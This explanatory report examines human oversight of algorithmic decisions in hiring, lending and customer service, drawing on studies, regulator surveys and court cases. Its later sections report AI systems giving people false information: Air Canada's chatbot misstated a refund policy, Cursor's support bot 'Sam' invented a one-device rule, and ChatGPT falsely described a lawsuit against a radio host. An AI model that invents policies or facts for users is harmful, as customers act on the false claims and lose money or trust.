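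The same game results always produce the same score, so the researchers could also find out how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them would have received at least 52 recommendations.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied for. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The average person in the records actually made 1.24 applications to pymetrics positions, so most never faced repeated rejection by this vendor.

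### Is one shared algorithm worse than many?

Algorithmic monoculture, a term that draws on the analogy of farms planting a single crop, means that many employers rely on the same or similar software. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the pymetrics study, argues that people have no real chance of a job unless a human considers their application, and that when firms share an algorithm, the same people lose this chance at every firm that uses it. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening.

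Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms there are. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. When every ranking is equally likely, each candidate's risk is one in three either way (2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible pairs). Under a shared ranking, the runner-up is rejected by the first firm but hired by the second, because the top candidate has already been hired.

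They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial group. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion. But if no algorithm were that biased, sharing one would guarantee that no group was excluded entirely, whereas a mixture of algorithms could still exclude a group by chance. They think human consideration does an applicant little good unless it changes who gets the job.

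Their reply counters the claim that shared screening creates more unemployment, but it has less force against the worry about long unemployment, which Bommasani and colleagues stress because evidence links it to poorer health and lost savings. Suppose the same three candidates compete every month for a year for two one-month jobs, at different firms each time. If all the firms share one fixed ranking, the same person is out of work for the whole year. If each firm ranks the candidates independently, each candidate can expect to be out of work for about four months. The total is 12 months in both cases, but many people would think it worse for one person to bear all of it.

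Hedden and Raghavan accept the objection that several different algorithms can together choose better than a single one of the same quality, since their mistakes partly cancel out and a single algorithm tends to stick to familiar kinds of candidate. An employer could in principle combine many algorithms into one, but it is unclear whether this is practical.

They also point out that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove. The pymetrics study supports this, because researchers could compare more than 700 positions using one vendor's files. If 156 employers had each used a different method, researchers would have had to persuade all of them to share their records.

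### Recruiters with and without recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues could see what the software recommended but not what hiring managers then did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers that next step, using the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and contact about 23 of them per job. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown the recruiters 100 recommended candidates, whom they may examine or skip. The recruiters can't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

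The records cover 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were chosen by the rate for men, so that 1 means equal rates:

| How candidates were chosen | Jobs | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.81 |
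| Recruiters who examined the recommendations, all candidates contacted | 37,070 | 0.85 |
| – those they took from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest lists. But the recruiters chose for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The jobs for which they looked may therefore have differed from the others in how many suitable women were available.

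The published averages suggest that recruiters tended to examine the AI's list for jobs where its recommendations scored higher. The AI made a list for every job, even if nobody opened it. Its top recommendations scored 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters examined the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The model did not change during the study, so this gap of about 0.03 must come from the jobs and the people available for them. Recruiters who used the AI had an advantage of 0.04 over those who did not, and most of that advantage may have nothing to do with the AI. Jobindex could find out by choosing at random which jobs come with recommendations.

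A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. Where recruiters examined the list, the AI's top picks scored 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted from that list scored 0.79. The recruiters therefore reduced the imbalance, unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who copied a biased tool's preferences almost exactly. However, the tasks differed, because the recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and could add anyone they found themselves, whereas the participants had to choose three people out of five.

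These ratios compare the people chosen with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job, so they don't prove bias against women. If Jobindex handled many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, the ratio would fall below 1 without any unfairness. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by repeating the calculation within 87 job categories. Recruiters still contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of the categories, including nursing and midwifery (ratio 0.87), where most of the CVs belong to women.

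### When AI conducts the interview

Field experiments avoid the Jobindex problem because researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. Jabarian and Henkel found that AI-led interviews led to 12% more job offers, which could simply reflect lower standards. However, Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. The latest version of the paper adds that the people hired were no less productive.

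Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to the AI's consistency. It covered the relevant topics more reliably than a large group of human interviewers, while still adapting to each applicant, so the recruiters had better information. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. The extra time suggests that the recruiters were not simply accepting the results without scrutiny. All 48 vacancies were for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and a short structured interview may suit that work better than most.

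Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested whether a report on an AI interview helps recruiters choose applicants. Two of the four authors work for micro1, the vendor of the system. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for software jobs completed an AI interview. Half were then assigned to recruiters who saw the AI's report as well as the CV, and half to recruiters who saw only the CV and an automated CV score. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group they came from. Finalists passed this interview 46% of the time if their recruiter had seen the report and 29% if not.

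With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, which compared the full AI process with ordinary screening for one vacancy, found a difference of 20 points among 70 finalists, but this difference could be due to chance. Both experiments measured success in an interview, not at work.

The reports seem to have helped by exposing exaggerated CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill but were then rated "Not Familiar" with it by the AI. An independent software developer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them. Recruiters could have made similar checks, since each report linked to the video and transcript, but they usually did not open the link.

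The AI interview also deterred many applicants. In the second experiment, about 75% of the 25,536 applicants invited to it never completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist these people but in practice did not consider them. No rule excluded them and nobody decided to reject them, so this is a clear case of implicit authority.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured how much interviews deter applicants. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to no interview, a live online interview or a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions on a platform with no interviewer present. Compared with applicants who had no interview, 53% fewer continued when assigned a recorded interview and 20% fewer when assigned a live one. Recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified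 applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete them.

Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same recordings. The AI gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. In shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates over 7 points higher. The process could therefore be fairer to women who finished the interview while driving away others who would have done well. An employer that examined only the scores would miss this loss of applicants.

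Avery and colleagues also looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior they were. This is evidence that the scores reflect real differences between applicants. But most of the largest US companies use the same tool, so some applicants may have found work partly because another employer's copy also scored them highly. In that case, the AI would look accurate because employers share a tool, which is what critics of monoculture object to.

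### Mortgage lenders and their software

US mortgage records allow a more direct comparison between a lender and an algorithm, because lenders must report both their own decision and the underwriting software's recommendation. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or one of two similar government-backed systems, which can't use race or neighbourhood.

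Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points before rounding. Much of it disappears when the comparison takes more of the applicants' circumstances into account:

| What the comparison takes into account | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
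| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender and other details | 2 points | 1 point |

If every lender had followed the software, the Black–White gap would still have been about 9 points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger loans relative to home value. Human discretion therefore did not create the overall gap. But among otherwise similar applicants, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had recommended, and more likely to approve White applicants whom it had not.

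The remaining 2 points may overstate the bias in those overrides. The software uses some facts that the researchers did not have, such as savings. When Bhutta and colleagues compared Black and White applicants who looked the same in the data, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend the Black applicants. The software can't use race, so the applicants must have differed in some way that the researchers couldn't see. The gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at the strictest, as one would expect if strict lenders were reacting to these differences.

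This explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software treated them almost exactly like similar White applicants, yet lenders refused them 1 and 1.4 percentage points more often, respectively. The gaps also varied widely between companies. Among the 100 largest lenders, at least ten had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for each of the three minority groups.

The study tests only whether lenders treated similar applicants differently, not whether a low credit score reflects earlier discrimination, for example by employers, or whether lenders have good reason to set stricter standards than the software. Bhutta and colleagues suspect that some of those standards disadvantage minority applicants and are not fully justified, because the government carries most of the risk on these loans.

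### What the public mortgage data leave out

Bhutta and colleagues used a confidential version of the records. The public version omits the applicant's credit score and the software's recommendation, which lenders did not report at all before 2018. Neither version records applicants' savings, their time in their current job or how well they documented their income. Both versions also omit people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying.

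These omissions can greatly change the result. *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) analysed nearly one million applications from 2007 to 2016, allowing for income, loan amount and location but not credit scores. It found that approval rates for Black applicants were 21.1 percentage points lower, and described this as strong evidence of possible algorithmic and systemic bias. The records from those years don't show what any algorithm recommended, so they can't support the claim about algorithmic bias. When Bhutta and colleagues used only the details available before 2018, they too could explain little of the gap.

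The same problem affects the claim that algorithms are fairer than loan officers. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises an influential older study by Bartlett and colleagues, which found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the study's estimates of rejections did not account for credit scores. In their own data, they found no clear sign that online lenders had smaller unexplained gaps between minority and other applicants.

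### Loan officers who change the AI's terms

The mortgage records show who received a loan but not whether the lender's overrides were wise. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the results of such overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI model make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

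For 18,490 loans from 2024, the researchers compared the officers' terms with those the AI had recommended:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The loan officers' decisions earned about 9% more on average than the AI's terms would have, but the AI's terms would have earned more on about 43% of loans. Officers did better when their notes contained information that the model lacked, such as whether a relative would help with repayments. They did worse at the busiest times of day, around public holidays, and when they came from the same town as the borrower.

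The AI's profit is an estimate, since nobody lent on its terms. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on a smaller loan at a higher rate. The officers also lent 27% more, so much of their extra profit may come from larger loans rather than better judgement about who would repay.

Costello, Down and Mehta have stronger evidence that discretion can help, because they assigned it at random. They studied companies that rely on a machine's estimate of the risk when they let business customers pay later. Half of these lenders received a slider to adjust the estimate. Their adjustments helped predict how customers' accounts later performed, though not for every type of customer. When people and machines work separately, however, the machines tend to do better. Chen and colleagues cite studies by Liu of small business loans and by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams of car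 loans in which algorithms outperformed human underwriters.

Overrides can be profitable but unfair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. A lender that judges its officers by profit alone could reward them for profitable overrides without noticing that they made more exceptions for White borrowers.

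Chen and colleagues had no records of refused applicants because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping them. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, since officers rarely refuse anyone the AI has approved, so the missing cases are ones where both agreed. But it matters to refused applicants, because no record remains that could show whether the AI and the officer were both wrong about them.

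### Who can see the records

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tried to remove bias from it. Outside researchers paid by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Adverse impact still occurred among real applicants for dozens of positions. Tests before release rely on assumptions about who will apply, and only results from the live system can show whether applicants for a particular job play the games differently from the people in the test data.

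Outsiders seldom get those results, because vendors and employers have little reason to share them. Pymetrics agreed not to edit or veto the study, but the researchers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and their access to the data expired at the end of 2025. The researchers know of no practical way to get other vendors' records and fear that their findings will discourage companies from volunteering. At Jobindex, only Kaya, as an employee, could use the data.

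Even a willing company may lack the information needed to check for bias. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that it would not influence recruiters, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many of the CVs. Hiding such details from recruiters may protect applicants, but deleting them makes it harder to check whether the protection works. A company can avoid this conflict by keeping the details available to auditors but hidden from recruiters.

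Mortgage lending is easier to study than hiring because US law requires lenders to report every application, including those they refuse. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider a similar duty for hiring software, based on the EU's rule that very large online platforms must give researchers access to data. US employers with at least 100 staff send the government yearly totals of their employees by race and sex, but these totals don't include rejected applicants.

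## What recruiters and firms say about their own oversight

Outsiders seldom get a company's records, so much of the evidence about human review comes from interviewing and surveying the people who do it. These methods can include companies that would never share their records, and can show why a recruiter trusts a tool. But they capture only what people believe about their own checking, or are willing to admit.

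### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati and colleagues held video interviews of about an hour with their 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. They encouraged each recruiter to reconstruct a recent hire, since people remember one real case better than their general habits. The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they made the hiring decisions themselves. Their accounts of the work often fitted poorly with this:

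| Recruiter | View of AI's role | Described practice |
|---|---|---|
| Senior recruitment specialist | She is still in control | Moves the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent approves to interview "almost blindly" |
| Director of recruitment | AI makes no real decisions in hiring | Has AI turn talks with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring guides, with little further work |
| Talent acquisition specialist | The screening tool is only a filter that saves her time | Sees no need to double-check whom it filters out |

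The senior specialist feels in control because the bot follows her instructions and she remains responsible for the result. Her employer may well hold her responsible, but she may not have looked at the applications. She decides what the bot looks for, but that doesn't show her whether it has read a particular CV correctly. If it wrongly leaves a good candidate among the other 85%, nobody will find out unless someone reads the application.

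The director's team had already used a scoring guide without noticing that the AI had included a criterion that did not belong in it. His staff later asked whether they should have questioned candidates about that criterion. According to Surati and colleagues, the guide led to inappropriate rankings. Reviewing each candidate would not have prevented this, because even a careful manager would have applied the wrong criterion. The director expected his staff to catch such errors, so he considered the mistake theirs, although the AI wrote the guide.

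AI also shaped what managers knew about candidates. One recruiter's interview summaries go to managers who rarely open the transcript, and the senior specialist copies AI summaries into candidates' scorecards. Another recruiter said she doesn't have to do anything more with an interview once the AI has summarised it.

Some of the contradictions are weaker than Surati and colleagues suggest. For example, one director says that an interview tool only transcribes, but also asks it to collect everything a candidate said about pay. That is closer to searching a document than to judging a person. The researchers also relied on what recruiters told them and did not watch them work, so a recruiter who puts a summary in the file may have read it first and not thought to mention it.

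### Pressure to use the tools

Recruiters can ignore a tool's advice more easily if they were free not to use the tool. Many of those interviewed felt they had little choice. One said her company had made using AI to be more productive a goal for the following year, and had assigned staff in every department to find ways to use it more. Another said her company was asking staff to use it. A chief executive instead described pressure from colleagues who wanted a company ChatGPT account, and said she had to ask them whether they needed one.

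Recruiters complained that AI lets people apply for jobs that plainly don't suit them, such as a salesperson applying to be a content editor, and they respond by filtering more applications automatically. They have also become suspicious of CVs that match the job description closely, and one treats words in bold type as a possible sign of AI. Since the models that Xu and colleagues tested preferred CVs they had written themselves, an applicant who uses AI may do better in automated screening but then put off the recruiter.

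When recruiters stop trusting CVs, many fall back on instinct and on whether a candidate suits the company's culture. One admitted that this leaves "so much room for bias". More human judgement at this stage may therefore make decisions less fair, even if it makes the review more effective by letting a person change the outcome.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to know the work well enough to spot a mistake. The talent acquisition specialist who trusts her filter asks an AI what kind of person each job description calls for, and uses AI to write her screening questions. She said she would know much more if someone trained her in the technology, and compared what she does now to reading from a prompter. If the AI misunderstands the job, she is unlikely to notice. A recruiter with one year's experience worried about being unable to work without ChatGPT.

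Other recruiters had gained skills, including one who learned to write spreadsheet formulas from ChatGPT's explanations. The interviews make a loss of skill plausible but can't measure it, because nobody tested the recruiters' abilities before and after they started using AI. New recruiters also depend on some kind of help even without AI.

Reports of the benefits also conflict. One director said AI saves 60% of the working day. The specialist with the filter had seen no surge in anyone's placements and blamed applicants' use of AI for new hires soon leaving their jobs.

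### Who agreed to be interviewed

Surati and colleagues recruited 22 participants. They messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 41 expressed interest and 19, or 3.4% of those messaged, took part. The other three came through an acquaintance and referrals. Participants had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how common such use is, and 22 people are too few to estimate how many recruiters skip their checks.

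It is hard to tell which way the selection of participants skewed the results. Recruiters who were proud of their AI systems may have been keener to talk, and those who knew they were breaking company policy may have stayed away. The researchers offered $50, withheld company names and worded some questions to make using AI sound normal, but three participants still held back details because of company policies. The interviews are good evidence that a recruiter can sincerely feel in control while checking very little.

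### A regulator compares claims with evidence

Unlike the interviewers, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) also looked at employers' documents. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at low scorers' answers, and in some cases did not intervene at all.

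In an earlier audit of companies that develop recruitment tools, the ICO noted that many had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions. An applicant could therefore be rejected because of a score that the vendor had sold as advice and the employer also saw that way.

The ICO found that because many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had neither told applicants about them nor set up the safeguards the law requires. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, but an applicant who believes a manager rejected her has less reason to ask for human review. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) now warns applicants that a score below a threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter can review the application. The ICO also found that many employers had not fully assessed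 whether their results were biased, though a few reviewed them regularly.

The ICO did not study what happened to individual applicants. Employers with the worst practices also had good reason not to volunteer, so actual practice may be worse than the ICO found. On the other hand, the ICO approached employers because it wanted to examine automated recruitment, and some told it they had stopped using such tools.

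The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Some may have been counting rejections based on "kill questions", which the ICO doesn't count as decisions.

### What banks and insurers report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, regularly survey those firms about AI. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in the series. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked about AI agents. The approximate numbers of firms below follow from the percentages:

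| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. They don't show what proportion of AI systems or decisions a person reviews. The survey was also voluntary, as Whittaker noted when it opened (*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so its results may not represent the whole industry.

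The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted individual uses of AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. The remaining 43% involved none. About a quarter of the 55%, or 13% of all uses, could make a range of decisions alone but required human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. The 2% here is a share of uses, while the 2% in the newer survey is a share of firms, so the matching figures don't mean that nothing changed in two years.

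The share of a firm's AI use cases that are fully automated can be misleading, because some systems make far more decisions than others. Suppose a lender has 50 AI systems, each with one use case. Staff use 49 of them 100 times a month each, and the other automatically decides 100,000 credit applications a month. Only 2% of the lender's use cases are fully automated, but that one system produces about 95% of its AI outputs.

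No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of several sensitive tasks, such as making payments or approving customer outcomes. These low figures are also weak evidence about refused borrowers, because a conventional credit model that refuses everyone below a cut-off is not an agent. A lender can use such a model and still be counted among the firms that neither use agents for these tasks nor plan to.

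Of the firms surveyed, 94% had a company-wide policy, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reviewed their systems periodically. Many also depend on outside suppliers. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A bank's account of its oversight may therefore rest partly on what its suppliers have told it.

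### What "human in the loop" can mean

Companies often say they keep a "human in the loop". They could mean that someone examines each case before the decision takes effect, as most people would assume. They could also mean that a person approves each output with a click, handles only the cases the software refers, checks a sample afterwards, or can switch the system off.

Suppose a lender's software receives 1,000 loan applications, approves 600, refuses 300 and sends 100 ambiguous ones to an underwriter, who reviews them all carefully and refuses 40. The lender can truthfully report effective human oversight of ambiguous decisions, even though the software alone made 300 of the 340 refusals, or 88%.

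The software also determines which cases are ambiguous enough to send to a person. If a borrower's file contains another person's debt, the software may classify the application as a clear refusal and not send it for human review, even though this is the kind of mistake that most needs it.

A survey could avoid the phrase and ask how many of last month's refusals a person reviewed before they took effect, and how many that person reversed. Many firms would have to check their records to answer.

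### Chatbots and the staff behind them

There is less evidence on customer service than on hiring or finance. In the UK survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% did so or planned to. These figures don't show how many replies staff read before or after they are sent. No large survey appears to cover that, or which department is accountable for a wrong reply.

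Responsibility is unclear even in a simple case like the shopper's coat. The returns team wrote the policy, another department may have left an old version on the website, and the technology team chose how the chatbot searches for documents. A vendor may supply the model, and the complaints team is probably the first to hear of the error. Each could reasonably think checking the chatbot's answers is someone else's job. The retailer can settle this by making one manager responsible for correcting wrong answers and contacting the customers who received them, and by giving that manager the power to make the other departments act.

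### Why self-reports probably overstate review

People who answer questions about oversight usually know they are supposed to check the AI's output. UK employers also have a legal reason to describe their review as meaningful. A compliance officer who fills in a survey may describe the written procedure because she has never watched anyone follow it.

Honest reviewers can also misjudge their own oversight. A manager may remember reading the best candidates' answers closely but forget the hundred candidates she rejected at a glance. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, some participants who called the tool's advice unimportant still changed many of their choices to match it.

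When the ICO compared employers' claims with other evidence, it found less human involvement than the employers had described. That comparison covers only one country and one kind of decision, and nobody has published an equivalent on this scale for lenders or retailers. Self-reports can also understate human involvement, because companies that sell automation like to advertise how little human work it needs, and a recruiter may check summaries out of habit without mentioning it.

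### What a company could log

A company can test its own claims by recording what reviewers do. For each case it needs the tool's recommendation, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, the final decision and, where possible, what happened later. Suppose an employer keeps such a log for 1,000 applications:

| Tool's recommendation | Applications | Average time | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
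| Interview | 400 | 120 seconds | 54 |
| Reject | 600 | 4 seconds | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 55 |

Reviewers spent four seconds per applicant on those the tool rejected, barely long enough to open a CV, so their review of this group was almost certainly nominal. The bottom row looks respectable, with almost a minute per application and an override rate of 5.5%, because it combines two groups that were treated very differently. Employers should therefore never average the two.

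Review time alone is weak evidence of effective oversight. The professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took only about 20 seconds per application when working without advice. A very short time can rule out effective review, but a long one doesn't prove it, because the reviewer may have left the file open while away.

The override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were right. The employer could check this by asking experienced recruiters to judge the same applications without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If these recruiters agree with 33 of the 55 overrides, the reviewer corrected 33 errors and introduced 22, a net gain of 11 correct decisions.

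The employer also needs to check the recommendations that the reviewer accepted. Suppose the second group of recruiters examines a random 100 of the 599 applicants whose rejection stood, and considers eight of them suitable. That would suggest that the tool and the reviewer wrongly rejected about 48 people, plausibly between 25 and 90, while the reviewer correctly reversed at most one rejection. This estimate relies on the second group's judgement of who would have done the job well, and that group may share the first reviewer's prejudices.

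A lender has better evidence for some overrides. Repayments eventually show whether an underwriter was right to lend to someone the software would have refused. But when she refuses someone it would have approved, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid.

An employer that has AI write its criteria should keep the original draft, the version that interviewers used and the name of whoever approved it, in addition to logs of individual cases. Those logs would not have revealed the faulty item in the recruiting director's scoring guide. If the two versions are nearly always identical, someone should check a few against the job itself. The employer can also record how often anyone opens the transcript behind an interview summary. A retailer whose staff approve chatbot drafts can record how long each draft was on screen and whether anyone edited it.

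Companies have a reason not to keep such records, because a log showing four seconds spent on each rejection would help an applicant argue that nobody had considered her. Regulators can give them a reason to keep records by asking for proof of review. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) describes good and poor practice, based partly on the regulator's supervision of firms. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to be ready to provide evidence that they meet the regulator's expectations.

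## Court cases and settlements over AI errors

A court can order a company to pay and can make it answer questions that a survey would not cover, such as whether anyone saw an application before the software rejected it. Few disputes over AI outputs have reached court, and in those that have, companies often argued about who was responsible for the output instead of defending it.

### "The chatbot is responsible for itself"

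Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and applied for the reduction within a week of buying the first ticket. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a CA$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

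Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and Christopher Rivers heard it. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, in which a seller carelessly gives a customer false information. Moffatt had to prove five things:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers decided |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
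| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no way to know which part of a website is right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price |

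Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so the defence that made the case famous is partly his own wording. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

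Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. This reasoning would help the shopper with the coat, whose retailer also had the right policy somewhere on its site. Another adjudicator might have found the point harder to decide, because the chatbot's reply included a link to the right page.

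The finding of negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to consider what reasonable care would require. A retailer might check 1,000 conversations a month and correct every error it finds, yet its chatbot could still invent a refund policy for one customer. Rivers's statement that a company is responsible for all the information on its website suggests that this customer should win. But negligence requires carelessness, and the decision does not settle whether the retailer could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

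The decision also leaves open whether small print would protect a company. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document setting out its conditions of carriage, but did not give Rivers a copy of them.

### CA$650.88

Moffatt was entitled to the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had quoted about CA$380 per flight by phone, and the airline offered no evidence of another figure. Rivers added the fixed charges and sales tax that Moffatt would have paid anyway:

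| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt paid | CA$794.98 | CA$845.38 |
| Bereavement fare with charges and tax | CA$464.23 | CA$505.25 |
| Difference | CA$330.75 | CA$340.13 |

These differences come to CA$670.88, but Rivers awarded CA$650.88 because his reasons contain two $10 errors in the airline's favour, one in the cost of the first discounted flight and one in the total Moffatt had paid. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay CA$812.02.

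The decision is famous but has little legal weight. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions, with Moffatt acting without a lawyer and an employee representing the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from older law on people's liability for the automated tools they program. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, but the reasoning does not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a reply that a language model made up.

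### An invented rule at Cursor

The support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, caused a similar problem in April 2025, but the dispute never went to court. Users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot called "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, though no such rule existed. Other users read about it online and some announced that they were cancelling, until Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, explained the mistake and apologised. He also said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

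Cursor users who cancelled because of the invented restriction would have struggled to win a case like Moffatt's, since they stopped paying the fee and may have had little loss to claim. Cursor probably lost more than they did. It also heard about the error quickly because its customers are programmers who discuss problems in public, which a bank's customers rarely do.

### "We warned that it makes mistakes"

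Companies have won some cases over what a chatbot said. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the answer, checked it and published nothing. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and had reason to doubt this answer would not take it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. Because the ruling rested on several grounds, it does not establish that a warning alone would have been enough.

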